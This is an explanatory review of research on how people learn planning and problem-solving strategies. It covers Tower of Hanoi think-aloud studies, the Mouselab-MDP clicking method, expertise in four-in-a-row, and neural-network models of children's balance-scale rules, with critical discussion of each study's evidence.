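She began by moving disk 1 to B, which is the wrong opening for five disks. After eight moves, she had disks 1 to 3 on B and disk 4 on C, where disk 5 needed to go, and she soon gave up. On her second attempt she moved disk 1 to C and finished in 31 moves. Then, without prompting, she set herself the puzzle with one disk, two, three and four before returning to five. She solved the five-disk puzzle a last time at the experimenter's request.

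Anzai and Simon found four strategies in this record. The woman started with guided trial and error. During her second attempt she also named intermediate goals, such as getting disk 5 to peg C. In the third episode, which began with the small puzzles, she reasoned recursively about disks, and in the last about whole stacks, or pyramids.

VanLehn (1989) analyzed the same record line by line in *Rule acquisition events in the discovery of problem solving strategies*, and the journal *Cognitive Science* published the analysis in 1991. All three of the solver's complete solutions consist of the same 31 moves, so VanLehn had to find evidence of learning between them in what she said. Her longer remarks fell almost entirely on moves 1, 5, 9 and every fourth move after that. If she had strictly followed guided trial and error, she would have had nothing to think about after the opening. VanLehn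 proposed that she avoided moving a disk twice in a row, made any forced move, and put disk 1 on disk 2 whenever she could. These habits determine three of every four moves, leaving one that needs thought.

That left 35 of her 130 moves that could reveal a change of strategy. VanLehn wrote a set of rules to account for them, used a computer to find which combination of rules best matched her words and moves, and looked for places where she began using a rule after passing up earlier chances to apply it. The result fitted 96% of her moves and stated goals. It placed all her learning in 11 episodes, each roughly estimated at 75 seconds. Long pauses, complaints or reflections accompanied ten of the 11, compared with 4% of her other moves.

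The comparison is partly circular, because VanLehn used unusual talk to help identify the episodes. VanLehn acknowledges this and repeats the comparison with only the first uses of the three new rules. Two of those three came with extra talk, compared with 10% of other moves. The difference remains, but it rests on three events. The 96% figure is also not adjusted for how freely VanLehn could change the rules to fit one person.

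The recursive rule seems to have started as a narrower one. After solving the two-disk puzzle, the woman remarked that disk 2 had to go to the bottom of C and that she had "naturally" thought of moving disk 1 to B. VanLehn interprets this as a rule about only those two disks and those pegs. With three disks, she first complained that it was getting difficult. Then she said that disk 3 had to go to C, which required moving 2 to B, which in turn required moving 1 to C. VanLehn infers that she had extended the rule to any pair of disks and then to any destination, and that she extended it to any starting peg during the four-disk puzzle, after another hesitation. The evidence for some of these steps is thin, such as an "um" in the middle of a sentence, and people pause for many reasons.

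She did not need a new rule when she found it. She had already solved the five-disk puzzle, and her older rules would have given her the right moves for three disks. VanLehn suggests that she deliberately set those rules aside to understand why her solution worked. Like the children who discovered a quicker way to add, she did not switch fully to the new method at once. She kept going back to an older rule for moving a two-disk stack out of the way. Twice she caught herself and restarted her reasoning, and on four other moves she used the old rule without noticing.

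Not everyone accepts that learning comes in such episodes. In a study VanLehn discusses, Schoenfeld, Smith and Arcavi searched recordings of a student learning to graph equations and found very few. The student learned slowly, and old ideas often came back. The researchers suggested that a connectionist network, an early kind of neural network, might model this learning better. VanLehn replied that the student was talking with a tutor, which would hide the signs of such episodes, and that a change of rules is hard to detect without a simulation. Both explanations are plausible, but the two studies differ too much in subject and method to show which is right.

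### Two people who found recursion and one who didn't

Ruiz and Newell (1989), in *Tower-noticing triggers strategy-change in the Tower of Hanoi*, compared this woman, whom they call AS, with two people they recorded themselves, RN and PD. RN and PD each solved the five-disk puzzle five times on a computer while thinking aloud. All three people began with guided trial and error. AS switched to a recursive strategy when she started her three-disk puzzle. RN switched halfway through his first solution, when disk 5 had reached its destination and the other four stood together on another peg. PD never switched, and he looked ahead only six times.

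In both AS and RN, recursion appeared within a single move. Before that, AS had set six subgoals and RN five. Three of hers and two of his were to move a two-disk tower, and they planned and carried out these moves. The rest were to move larger towers, and each time they dropped the goal and made a move by guided trial and error. Both had begun to think in terms of towers before they could work out how to move the larger ones.

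Whether AS changed suddenly therefore depends on what we measure. Her moves did not change, but her spoken chains of goals suddenly grew longer about half an hour into the session, by VanLehn's estimate of the time per line. She had already been setting and dropping goals, however, and the rule she found took several more steps to become general. In a network approaching an abrupt transition, the counterpart of an abandoned subgoal would be a future move that a probe can read but that does not yet affect the network's choice.

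### Whether noticing towers causes the change

Ruiz and Newell propose that recursion begins when a person notices *subtowers*, stacks of consecutive disks starting with disk 1, and assumes that they can move as units. Everyone in their comparison found a two-disk tower trivial. A person who notices subtowers can treat a four-disk tower as two parts, a three-disk tower on top of disk 4, and apply the reasoning they already use for two disks: move the upper part aside, move the lower part, and put the upper part back. Since the upper part is also a tower, they can repeat this reasoning until the upper part is a single disk.

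People solving the puzzle have plenty of chances to notice subtowers. In a perfect five-disk solution, 12 of the 32 positions have a subtower alone on a peg, and the solver encounters the subtowers in order of size. RN referred to them explicitly six times before starting to plan recursively. PD mentioned them five times before he began looking ahead, but only vaguely or when he was about to complete one, and never while planning a move.

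Ruiz and Newell built the account into Soar, a general computer model of human thinking that Newell and others developed. When Soar's rules don't settle what to do next, it sets a subgoal to resolve the difficulty and stores the result as a new rule. Their version gradually stored rules for recognising towers inside larger towers. Once it treated those towers as movable, it became recursive immediately, because it reasoned about towers and disks in the same way. As in the model of the arithmetic shortcut, gradual learning produced a sudden change in behaviour. With further practice the program stored individual moves and stopped reasoning them out, just as RN remembered the opening move on his fourth attempt. Someone who tested only the finished program might therefore conclude that it had never planned.

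The program matched 77% of AS's moves and 67% of RN's on their first attempts, and nearly all of their moves on later ones. It also became recursive at the same points as they did, but this is weak support for the theory because Ruiz and Newell added the rules for noticing towers by hand, at the points where AS and RN had begun to notice them. As with SCADS, the simulation shows only that the proposed mechanism could produce the change, and it does not explain why people notice towers.

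The human evidence comes from three people, two who used towers in their planning and one, PD, who did not. PD may have differed from the others in other ways, such as how much he wanted to understand the puzzle, and people may notice towers because they are already beginning to reason recursively. Welsh and Huizinga (2005) gave 87 young adults 60 four-disk problems and examined why their performance varied substantially, so three people are unlikely to cover the range.

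Even AS's record is ambiguous. According to VanLehn, AS was already moving two-disk stacks as units in her second episode, which fits the theory. But she didn't state a goal of moving a larger stack until the fourth episode, well after she had reasoned recursively about single disks. VanLehn thinks AS probably noticed a pattern in her solution rather than in the towers, though the evidence is too weak to rule out either.

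Guimberteau (2003), in *Developing Problem Solving Competence*, fits a third account to the same record, based on what the disks appear to allow a person to do. In this account, the solver starts by trying to empty the first peg from the top, and learns to focus on the largest disk only when it stands alone and can move. VanLehn counts several other programs that pass through some or all of AS's strategies in quite different ways. One person's words can show the order in which strategies appeared, but many mechanisms would produce that order. To test whether noticing towers causes recursion, researchers could point out the towers to a randomly chosen half of a large group of beginners and see whether more of them start using a recursive strategy than in the other half.

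### Forty-five preschoolers over several weeks

Miller (2011), in *Self-Explanation and Planning*, followed more learners for longer. The 45 children, aged between four and six, took part in up to five sessions over six to eight weeks. They used a three-disk version in which the disks were a daddy, a mommy and a baby monkey, and the pegs were trees. Problems needed two to seven moves.

Miller assigned the children at random to three groups of 15. In each of the three middle sessions, one group solved ten problems. These children had to say how they would solve each problem before starting, then describe each move as they made it. A second group solved the same problems without being asked to explain. The third drew pictures. All the children took the same test of up to 14 problems at the beginning and end.

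Klahr and Robinson had found that preschoolers use parts of adult strategies, such as moving a disk towards its goal or clearing another out of its way. Miller similarly coded single moves, counting a disk moved to its goal as a sub-goal move and a disk moved out of the way as an obstruction move. Each of these moves earned one point, plus two more if it was the best available or one more if it was legal but not the best. This coding shows whether a move suits a plan, but not whether the child had one. A child who puts a disk on the goal peg because disks belong there scores the same as a child who has worked out the whole sequence.

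On average, the children solved 8.7 problems in the first test and 11.1 in the last. Asking for explanations had no detectable effect on how fast they improved, and the children who drew pictures gained about as much as those who practised. The group asked to explain happened to start ahead, which left it less room to improve. An explanation also only had to name a disk and a place, as in "The small disc goes here", so many of the children described a move without giving a reason for it.

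Individual children made more correct first moves in sessions with more explanations, but this link disappeared when Miller adjusted for memory and verbal ability. The strategy scores predicted the number of problems solved even after such adjustments. That result is less informative than it seems, because the scores gave extra points for the best moves, which are also the moves that solve problems. In the first and last tests, children who did well also received more problems, which gave them more chances to earn points.

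Average strategy scores rose over the weeks, but individual children's scores went up and down between sessions. This fits the overlapping waves account, but the study probably missed the period of fastest change, because the sessions were more than a week apart and the children who practised were already solving about nine out of ten problems in the middle sessions. Miller describes an earlier study in which Fireman gave six- and seven-year-olds up to three minutes to solve one seven-move problem. Those who succeeded made more errors and more poor first moves than those who failed. Fireman took this to mean that the successful children were building a strategy by trial and error. Miller objects that they may just have made more moves of every kind in the time allowed.

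After the last test, Miller gave the children a disguised version of the puzzle with the same rules, using nested boxes as frogs and mats as lily pads. Children who had been good at the original puzzle in the first session tended to do well, but those who had improved most since then did no better than the rest. Miller concluded that what they had learned did not transfer. However, the children solved an average of 10.4 problems with the boxes, closer to their last score on the original puzzle than to their first. The boxes may have been easier to handle, or all the children may have transferred some of what they had learned. The study had no group that started with the boxes, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

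## Adults learning to plan, measured trial by trial

Psychologists who study the Tower of Hanoi have to infer a person's plans from remarks, or from moves that someone without a plan might also have made. Cognitive scientists have since found two ways to measure planning more directly. In one, people must click on each outcome they want to consider. In the other, researchers fit a model of search to people's moves in a game and track how the model changes with practice.

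### Paying to look ahead

The clicking method goes back to Mouselab, a 1989 program for studying choices between things like apartments. It hid each apartment's rent, size and location and recorded which facts people uncovered with the mouse, and in what order. *A computational process-tracing method for measuring people's planning strategies* (Jain, Callaway and colleagues, 2022) describes an extension called Mouselab-MDP. MDP stands for Markov decision process, a series of choices in which the current state and the chosen action determine the reward and the next state.

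In the standard version, a spider starts at the centre of a web. It moves left, up or right, continues one step in the same direction, and then turns left or right. This gives six routes through 12 locations. Each location hides one of four equally likely gains or losses, which are small near the centre and reach plus or minus $48 at the ends of the routes. Before moving, the player can click on any location and pay $1 to reveal its value. The player then picks a route and receives the three values along it, minus the fees.

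Each click stands for one planning operation, which is to think of a place the spider could go and estimate how good going there would be. Since the ends matter most, a nearly optimal strategy is to click on them in any order, stop on finding $48, and go there. This takes 3.3 clicks on average and finds a $48 location in 82% of webs. Beginners often check only the nearest locations, or move without clicking at all. Jain and colleagues think people improve through metacognitive reinforcement learning, their term for learning by trial and error which mental operations to perform.

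### From clicks to strategies

People rarely carry out a strategy perfectly, and several strategies can produce the same clicks. Jain and colleagues therefore infer the most probable strategies in four steps.

The researchers first built a list of candidate strategies by going through the clicks from an experiment one trial at a time. Whenever no strategy on the list could account for a trial, they added one that could. The final list had 79 strategies, including random clicking and no clicking. They then used a clustering program to group strategies that produce similar clicks, which gave 13 types. The table shows five of these types, with how often people used each after practice on the standard web and how well it performed on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best).

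| Type of strategy | What the person clicks on | Share of trials | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximising goal-setting with limited backward planning | Ends of routes, until a very good one turns up | 62.9% | 1.00 |
| Frugal planning | Little or nothing | 11.0% | 0.00 |
| Local search | Locations near those already explored | 5.5% | 0.92 |
| Myopic planning | Only locations one step away | 4.7% | 0.41 |
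| Frugal goal-setting | A few of the ends | 3.8% | 0.75 |

The second step gives each strategy a probability of producing any sequence of clicks. The researchers describe every possible click by 51 features, such as how many steps ahead it looks and how uncertain the value there is. A strategy is a set of weights on these features. If the weighted features of click c add up to a score u(c), the probability of that click is

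P(c) = exp(u(c)/τ) / [sum of exp(u/τ) over all available options],

where stopping counts as one of the options and τ controls how random the clicking is. Suppose three options have scores of 2, 1 and 0. With τ = 1, the person picks the best option 67% of the time, and with τ = 0.5, 87% of the time. Multiplying the probabilities of all the clicks in a trial gives the probability of the whole sequence under that strategy.

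The third step is an assumption about how strategies persist. Each person uses exactly one strategy per trial. On the next trial they keep it with probability p, and otherwise jump to any of the other 78 with equal probability:

P(same strategy) = p, and P(a particular other strategy) = (1 − p)/78.

Jain and colleagues also tried a version in which people tend to move to similar strategies, but it fitted the data less well.

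Finally, the program uses Bayes' rule to combine the two kinds of probability. It selects the series of strategies with the highest product when the probability of the series is multiplied by the probability of the person's clicks given that series. It finds this series with the Viterbi algorithm, a standard shortcut that avoids trying every possible series.

The persistence assumption strongly affects which changes the method can detect. If p were 0.5, for example, keeping strategy A would have a probability of 0.5, and moving to a particular strategy B would have a probability of about 0.006. The program would then infer a lasting switch to B only if the clicks from that point on were more than 78 times as likely under B as under A. If the person used B once and went back to A, the clicks on that single trial would have to be more than 6,000 times as likely under B as under A, because the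 series would contain two switches. This prevents many false alarms, but it could also make the program miss an isolated first use of a new strategy, which is what Siegler and Jenkins were looking for when they watched children add.

### Testing the method

To check the method, Jain and colleagues simulated 2,500 people doing 31 trials each. The program picked the correct strategy out of 79 on 80% of trials, and the correct type of strategy on 92%. Accuracy ranged from 76% for simulated people who chose strategies at random to 88% for those who switched in the way the method assumes. But the simulated people used only strategies from the list, and their clicks followed the same formula that the program used to interpret them. So the test shows that the program can tell these strategies apart, but not that real people use them.

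Data from real people partly support the method. On the standard web, people's clicks had an average probability of 0.38 under the best-fitting strategy and 0.10 under random clicking, but choosing the best of 79 strategies afterwards would by itself raise the first figure somewhat. When the researchers instead put the largest gains and losses next to the centre, the method classified most people as planning myopically, which is the best approach for that layout.

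The researchers also applied the method to an experiment with 164 people, who did ten practice trials and then 20 test trials. During practice, one group received feedback on every click, including which click the optimal strategy would have made. Another group received feedback only on the spider's moves, and a third received none. According to the method, people used the nearly optimal strategy on 58% of trials after feedback on clicks, 24% after feedback on moves, and 31% after no feedback. The first group also earned about 35 points per trial, compared with about 28 in each of the other groups. Detecting this effect was an easy test of the method, which only had to identify clicks that people had been taught to make.

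### Routes to better planning

In *Measuring how people learn how to plan*, Jain, Callaway and Lieder (2019) applied an earlier version of the method, with 38 strategies, to 176 people who practised without feedback. The share of trials on which people didn't plan fell from about 34% in the first five trials to 25% in the last five. Over the same period, use of the nearly optimal strategy rose from about 4% to 30%.

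Of the 49 people who reached the nearly optimal strategy, most used at least one other strategy between their first and that one. Just before reaching it, many planned too much. Some clicked on every end even after finding the best possible value, while others examined the paths to ends they had no reason to choose. They seem to have learned to look far ahead before they learned to stop looking.

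Over a third of the 176 people never changed strategy, and most of these never planned. They also made about twice as many mistakes on questions that checked their attention, so some of them may not have been trying. Among those who changed, 85% followed a sequence of strategy types that nobody else followed. Some of this variety is probably an artefact, because misidentifying the strategy on a trial can add a step that never happened. Even so, the sequences varied enough that an average learning curve would describe few individuals.

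The 2019 paper also uses these data to test Siegler's theory of overlapping waves, which says that each learner has several strategies at once. On any given trial, about two strategies were each used by significantly more than 5% of people, and strategies that performed better became more common. The first result is limited support for the theory, because it would also occur if each person used only one strategy and different people used different ones. No strategy became more common across the whole group and then faded. Most of the successful learners did adopt a strategy and later drop it, but they used different ones at different times, so averaging across people hid the pattern. In the 2022 data, two types of strategy did become more common and then fade across the group.

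It remains unclear whether people change their planning gradually or abruptly. In 2019, Jain and colleagues classified 59% of strategy changes as gradual, meaning that the old and new strategies produced similar clicks, and 41% as abrupt. In 2022, using a longer list of strategies, they found no tendency for people to switch to similar ones. The answer depends on which strategies researchers list and how they measure similarity. Sorting every trial into a fixed category also makes a slowly changing strategy look like a series of steps.

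### Does clicking change the planning?

The method assumes that clicks reveal planning without altering it, which is doubtful because clicking takes time and here also costs money. Lohse and Johnson, cited by Jain and colleagues, compared the original Mouselab with eye tracking and found that people who had to click gathered less information and, to some extent, gathered it in a different order. Jain and colleagues expect the same in their task, but argue that comparisons between conditions should still hold if the cost of clicking doesn't change the direction of the effect. They also suggest that paying for information may resemble ordinary planning, in which imagining an outcome takes effort.

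Frederick Callaway, who worked on the clicking method, later criticised it with Yu and Mattar in *Revealing human planning strategies with eye tracking* (2024). They call it heavy-handed and think it probably leads people to plan differently than they would in real life. In their own task, 11 locations form a circle, with arrows showing the possible moves. A location's points appear only while the participant looks at it, and each participant has 15 seconds to plan and move. The analysis covers 2,585 trials from 28 people.

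These people looked mostly at locations they could reach soon. Before the first move, they looked an average of 1.55 times at each location one step away and 0.26 times at each location five steps away. This roughly agrees with the clicking studies, where people also mostly click on the nearest locations first when values vary equally everywhere in the web, as they do in the circle. Eye movements also showed, as clicks cannot, that people often returned to locations they had already seen. These repeated looks did not make the points there count for more in their choices. Callaway and colleagues tentatively suggest that people were retracing the arrows because they couldn't keep all the possibilities in mind. In the clicking task, a revealed value stays on the screen, so people have much less to remember.

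Eye tracking is open to a similar objection, since looking at a number isn't the same as planning. Callaway and colleagues reply that people often plan by looking things up, for example on maps and calendars. This is reasonable, but it makes both tasks better evidence about how people gather information for a plan than about how they predict consequences in their heads. A player who clicks until $48 appears can read the answer on the screen without predicting anything. The tasks also differ in layout, time limit and rewards, so comparing their results can't show how much clicking changes planning. To measure that, researchers would need to give people the same webs with and without clicking. A language model that writes out its plan raises a similar problem, because it may plan differently when it has to answer immediately.

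### Thirty people learn four-in-a-row

Researchers can avoid interfering with planning by inferring it from ordinary moves, but this requires a detailed model of how people choose moves. *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, 2026) reports that cognitive scientists now mainly model human planning as search through a tree of possible moves. *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) used such a model to study what changes as people get better at a game.

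Two players take turns placing pieces on a board of four rows and nine columns, and the first to get four in a row wins. The model starts with a heuristic that scores a position by counting patterns. For the player about to move,

V = centre + C × (own patterns) − (opponent's patterns) + noise.

The first term raises a position's value when the player's pieces are nearer the middle than the opponent's. The patterns are two, three or four pieces in a line, each with its own weight. C adjusts for the advantage of moving next, since a player with three in a row can win at once on their own turn, but the opponent can block the line if they move first.

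The model then searches. Suppose Black has two promising moves, worth 2.3 and 1.8. The model examines White's three replies to the first, which lead to positions worth 4.8, 5.2 and 0.3 to Black. White would choose the last, so Black's first move is now worth only 0.3, and the model turns to the second. It keeps following the line that currently looks best for both players and discards moves that look much worse than the alternatives. After each round, it stops with a fixed probability. To imitate the mistakes people make when their attention lapses, the model also ignores some patterns at random on each move.

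In games between 40 people, the model predicted 41% of moves not used to fit it, far more than chance. Versions without search did worse. In a separate experiment, ten players also tended to look at the squares that the model examined. These results are good evidence that people search in this game.

To study learning, the researchers had 30 people play against computer opponents in five sessions, no more than two days apart. They fitted the model to each person's moves in each session and calculated three measures:

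- *Planning depth* is the length of the line of best moves the model finds, averaged over a fixed set of positions.
- *Feature drop rate* is the probability of overlooking a pattern.
- *Heuristic quality* is how closely the heuristic's scores match the true outcome under perfect play.

The players gained an average of 90 points, plus or minus 26, on the Elo rating system used in chess. A 90-point lead means an expected score of about 63% against the weaker player. Planning depth grew by about a quarter of a move per session, and players overlooked patterns less often. Van Opheusden and colleagues attribute about 36 points of the gain to deeper planning and 46 to fewer lapses of attention, and estimate that slightly worse heuristics lowered ratings by 6.6 points. The net effect is about 75 points, which leaves 15 unexplained. The uncertainty is 11 points for planning and 12 for attention,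 so the study doesn't show that attention mattered more.

The players moved slightly faster in later sessions, so longer thinking does not explain their deeper planning. But the estimated depth of four to six moves is higher than people report. The model ends each search at a random point, so it often continues after its choice is settled. With a more sensible stopping rule, the estimates were lower but still increased with practice. The increase is therefore more trustworthy than the estimated number of moves.

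This study is less fine-grained than the clicking experiments because estimating a person's search depth with the model requires a whole session of moves. People were already doing this kind of search in the first session, and the study measures how they got better at it. The results would not show a sudden change within a session or the first time a person searched at all.

### More time without better play

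If the measure of planning depth is valid, people should plan less deeply when they have less time. Van Opheusden and colleagues tested this with another 30 people, who had 5, 10 or 20 seconds for each move. With more time, players planned more deeply but did not play detectably better. According to the fitted model, they also overlooked more patterns, which cancelled out the advantage of planning more deeply.

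The researchers had predicted the change in depth, but they explained the missing benefit only afterwards. It isn't obvious why extra time should make people less attentive. And if depth can increase without any improvement in play, we can be less sure that depth caused the 36-point gain in the learning experiment. Likewise, a network that searches may fail to improve with extra computation, so the lack of a thinking-time benefit doesn't rule out planning.

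The researchers then analysed games by 1,000 users of a phone app, each of whom had played at least 100 times. Again, depth increased and lapses became rarer, but this time heuristic quality also improved. The app users had started with considerably worse heuristics than the laboratory players, who may have had little room to improve theirs. The small loss in the laboratory experiment therefore doesn't show that learning better heuristics is unimportant.

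### Deeper search or better recognition

Psychologists have long debated whether experts look further ahead or recognise more of what they see. In *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search* (1996), Fernand Gobet and Herbert Simon reported that a top chess grandmaster played only slightly worse against about half a dozen grandmasters at once than in ordinary tournaments. With so little time for each move, the player must have relied largely on recognition. In 2003, Chabris and Hearst presented new data on grandmasters' mistakes as evidence for search. Gobet responded in *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess* by defending the importance of recognition.

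These explanations are hard to separate because recognition can make search deeper. Suppose a player has time to examine 64 final positions. If four moves seem worth considering at each step, the player can look three moves ahead, since 4³ = 64. A player who recognises at a glance that two of the four are bad at each step can look six moves ahead, since 2⁶ = 64. Gobet and Simon make this point in the title of a 1998 paper, *Pattern Recognition Makes Search Possible*. Gobet's *A pattern-recognition theory of search in expert problem solving* (1997) adds that familiar patterns may help players store information quickly and make up for what fades from the mind's eye during a long calculation.

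Pattern recognition could also be mistaken for search. For example, two lines of two pieces may cross at an empty square. A piece placed there makes two lines of three, and the opponent can block only one of them. A novice finds this move by working out the block and the win that follows, but an experienced player may already know the shape. The heuristic in the four-in-a-row model doesn't include such a shape, so the model might account for the experienced player's move with deeper planning.

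Van Opheusden and colleagues found that stronger players planned more deeply in all the alternative models they tried, including one with an additional three-piece pattern, but they accept that they can't rule out patterns they haven't thought of. Eye movements could help distinguish planning from pattern recognition, because a player who knows a shape doesn't need to look at the squares where later moves would go. The researchers didn't track participants' eyes in the learning experiment, though.

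Van Opheusden and colleagues also showed board positions for ten seconds each to 19 people who had completed the five sessions and 19 who didn't know the game, then asked them to reconstruct each position from memory. The trained players were better at reproducing patterns that matter in the game. In one example, 84% of them correctly placed a row of three, compared with 42% of the others. The researchers suggest that practice sharpens people's perception of these patterns, so they can evaluate positions faster and search further in the same time. This fits the finding that players planned more deeply while moving faster, but it remains a hypothesis because the researchers didn't test whether changing people's perception affected their search.

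If it is right, the 36 points for deeper planning partly reflect better recognition. The 46 points for attention arguably do too, since a player who overlooks fewer patterns is recognising more of them. Heuristic quality measures only how well players weigh the patterns they notice. The split is therefore useful for describing what changed in the model, but it doesn't divide the improvement between search and recognition.

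In the commentary *Searching for answers*, Gobet and Waters (2023) accept that players searched more deeply as their skill improved, but note that the game is relatively simple. Gobet's agreement matters because much of his earlier work emphasised recognition. The balance between search and recognition may be different in chess, which has far more patterns to learn. In *The cognitive difference between amateur and expert chess players*, Petrova (2026) describes a recent study in which even novices relied heavily on recognising familiar arrangements of pieces.

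## Gradual learning that looks like a change of strategy

The clicking method and the four-in-a-row model both describe people in terms of procedures, on the assumption that people have them. A neural network can fit such a description even if nothing inside it stores separate procedures or chooses between them. Psychologists have argued about this problem since the late 1980s, when they began giving neural networks a test designed for children.

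### Four rules for a balance scale

The test uses a beam on a central support, with pegs at regular distances on each side. The experimenter holds the beam still and puts identical blocks on one peg on each side. The child predicts which side will drop, or whether the beam will balance. The correct method is to multiply the number of blocks on each side by their distance from the support. The side with the larger product, or torque, will drop.

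Siegler proposed in 1976 that children use one of four rules. Under Rule I, they compare only the numbers of blocks. Rule II adds a comparison of distances when the numbers are equal. Under Rule III, they always consider both, but guess when the two conflict. Rule IV compares torques. Each rule predicts a different pattern of answers:

| Problem | Rule I | Rule II | Rule III | Rule IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
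| Both sides identical | right | right | right | right |
| Only the numbers differ | right | right | right | right |
| Only the distances differ | wrong | right | right | right |
| Conflict, side with more blocks drops | right | right | guess | right |
| Conflict, side with greater distance drops | wrong | wrong | guess | right |
| Conflict, beam balances | wrong | wrong | guess | right |

Siegler gave each child four problems of each kind and allowed a few exceptions to the predicted pattern. About 90% of the children fitted one of the rules.

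### A network that fits the rules without containing them

*Nature, Nurture, and Connections* (McClelland and Jenkins, 1991) describes a small network that McClelland had trained on the same task. Its inputs represent the number of blocks on each side of the beam and their distance from the fulcrum. These inputs feed four hidden units, two for blocks and two for distance. The hidden units feed two outputs, one for each side. If one output exceeds the other by more than a third, the network's answer is that the side with the larger output drops. Otherwise its answer is "balance".

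After a short initial period, the network's answers fit one of Siegler's rules on 85% of tests across four training runs. The network usually progressed from Rule I through Rule II to Rule III, and sometimes met the criterion for Rule IV. But it did the same kind of calculation throughout, and its program contained none of the rules.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose that when the numbers of blocks are equal, the gap between the two outputs is

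gap = s × (difference in distance),

and that training steadily raises s. With five pegs on each side, the largest possible difference is 4. When s is 0.08, the gap never exceeds 0.32, so the answer is always "balance", as Rule I predicts. When s reaches 0.1, the network is right only for a difference of 4. At 0.2 it is right for differences of 2 or more, and at 0.34 for all of them, as Rule II predicts. An observer would record a change of rule, although only one number has grown.

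In McClelland's network, the weights that process distance hardly changed at first. They then became organised over about 20 rounds of training, while the answers still followed Rule I. Soon afterwards, the answers changed quickly. McClelland and Jenkins explain that a weight leading into a hidden unit has little effect while the weights leading out of it are small, so gradient descent changes it only slightly. As the outgoing weights grow, so do the corrections to the incoming ones, and learning speeds up.

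The stages also depended on two choices McClelland made. He made problems with equal distances five or ten times as common in training as other problems, because he assumed that children have more experience with weight than with distance. He also had the network process weight and distance separately before combining them. McClelland and Jenkins report that without the first assumption the network would learn both cues equally fast, and that without the second the stages would be much less clear.

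### Whether networks fall into the same classes as children

Answers that fit a rule may not be enough to show that a learner uses it. *Rule transition on the balance scale task* (Jansen, Raijmakers and Visser, 2007) lists stricter criteria, including that answers follow the same pattern in different parts of a test, that the change between rules is discontinuous, and that the rule carries over to other tasks.

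Jansen and colleagues favour latent class analysis to check for consistent patterns. It assumes that each learner belongs to one of a few hidden groups, each with its own probability of answering each item correctly, and estimates the groups from the answers. Most of the groups found in children's answers matched Siegler's rules, but some reflected new rules, such as adding the number of blocks and their distance instead of multiplying them. They report that the same analysis could not classify the behaviour of McClelland's network into rules, although the network had done well by Siegler's scoring.

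*Re-thinking stages of cognitive development* (Quinlan, van der Maas and Jansen, 2007) applied the method to cascade-correlation networks, which add hidden units as they train. These networks did form classes. Some matched rules that people use, but others matched rules that nobody had observed in people. The networks also failed to master torque.

In a reply, *Rule following and rule use in the balance-scale task* (Shultz and Takane, 2007) argued that latent class analysis tends to find small, unreliable classes, and that researchers should discount them. *Towards better computational models of the balance scale task* (Van der Maas, Quinlan and Jansen, 2007) answered with simulations in which the method detected small classes reliably. Neither reply settles whether separate classes exist. Even if sensitivity to distance varies smoothly across learners, a method that looks for groups may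 divide them into several.

The complaint about torque led to a better test. Dandurand and Shultz (2009), in *Modeling Acquisition of a Torque Rule on the Balance-scale Task*, point out that adding weight and distance gives the right answer to many problems that seem to require multiplying them. Suppose two blocks are on the third peg to the left and one block is on the fourth peg to the right. The torques are 6 and 4, so the left side drops, but both sums are 5, so a learner who adds would predict balance. With five pegs and up to five blocks on each side, adding gives the wrong answer to only 52 of the 200 conflict problems, so only those 52 can distinguish a learner who multiplies from one who adds.

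Dandurand and Shultz also built a system that acquires a genuine torque rule. One network learns from examples, and a second receives the torque formula ready-made, as a pupil might in a science lesson. When confidence in the first network's answer is low, a separate module uses the second network's answer instead. Unlike McClelland's network, this system switches between procedures. But its designers supplied both the formula and the switch, so it isn't evidence that ordinary training would produce either.

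### Apparent jumps in children and networks

If a learner moves from one rule to another, intermediate behaviour should be rare. *Stagewise cognitive development* (Van der Maas and Molenaar, 1992) uses criteria for such a change from catastrophe theory, the mathematics of systems in which small, smooth changes produce sudden ones. One sign is that scores cluster at two levels with few in between. Another is *hysteresis*, where behaviour changes at a different point depending on the direction from which the learner approaches it.

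Jansen and van der Maas looked for these signs in 314 children aged 6 to 10. The children answered a series of problems with equal numbers of blocks, in which the difference in distance grew and then shrank. A child who shows hysteresis might start answering correctly at a difference of 4 and continue until the difference has fallen to 2. Seven children showed this pattern. Another 26 showed a "sudden jump", meaning that once they started answering correctly, they continued to the end. The children's test scores also formed two clusters. Jansen and van der Maas concluded that the change from Rule I to Rule II was discontinuous.

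*A connectionist model of a continuous developmental transition* (Schapiro and McClelland, 2009) reproduced these signs with a version of McClelland's network that added random noise and a simple form of attention. After each answer, the program adjusts how strongly the network responds to blocks and to distance, in the direction that would have made the same answer more definite. A correct answer to an easy distance problem can therefore help with a harder one, even though the connection weights stay fixed during the test. Of 1,680 simulated test sessions, 2.0% showed hysteresis and 5.2% showed a sudden jump, compared with 2.2% and 8.3% of the children. A continuous process can evidently produce the signs that researchers had taken as proof of a discontinuity.

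Schapiro and McClelland also argue that most of the children changed gradually, but the evidence is weaker. On the tests before and after the series, a child using Rule I would score 1 and a child using Rule II would score 4. Of the children who started at 1 and improved, 57% ended at 2 or 3. Schapiro and McClelland interpret these scores as partial sensitivity to distance, though a child who had adopted Rule II and made one slip would also score 3. The other 43% ended at 4 or 5, compared with only 11% of the corresponding network sessions.

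The attention mechanism also resets at the start of each session, so it doesn't explain why an improvement would last. In a separate experiment by Jansen and colleagues, 29 of the 35 children who moved from Rule I to Rule II during testing were still using Rule II two weeks later. Schapiro and McClelland accept that some children may use explicit rules.

Schapiro and McClelland's account differs from Siegler's overlapping waves theory, although both predict mixed answers during a transition. For example, a child may be right about large differences in distance but say "balance" for small ones. Siegler's theory explains this as alternation between two rules. Schapiro and McClelland attribute it to a single, graded sensitivity to distance, and object that Siegler's account needs an extra mechanism to explain why a larger difference would trigger a different rule.

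### Saddle points and the stages of a mouse's learning

The interaction between incoming and outgoing weights can make training pause and then speed up. Boyd-Meredith, Holobetz and Saxe (2025), in *Stage-like Emergence of Task Strategies in Animals and in Neural Networks*, illustrate this with two weights in a row. The network multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂, and its output should equal its input, so any pair with w₁w₂ = 1 is a solution. For an input of 1, we can write the error, or loss, as

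L = ½(1 − w₁w₂)².

The slope of the loss is −(1 − w₁w₂)w₂ with respect to w₁, and −(1 − w₁w₂)w₁ with respect to w₂. When both weights are zero, both slopes are zero, so gradient descent leaves the weights unchanged even though the output is wrong. Raising both weights together would lower the loss, while raising one and lowering the other would increase it. Such a point is called a *saddle point*, because a saddle also curves up in one direction and down in another.

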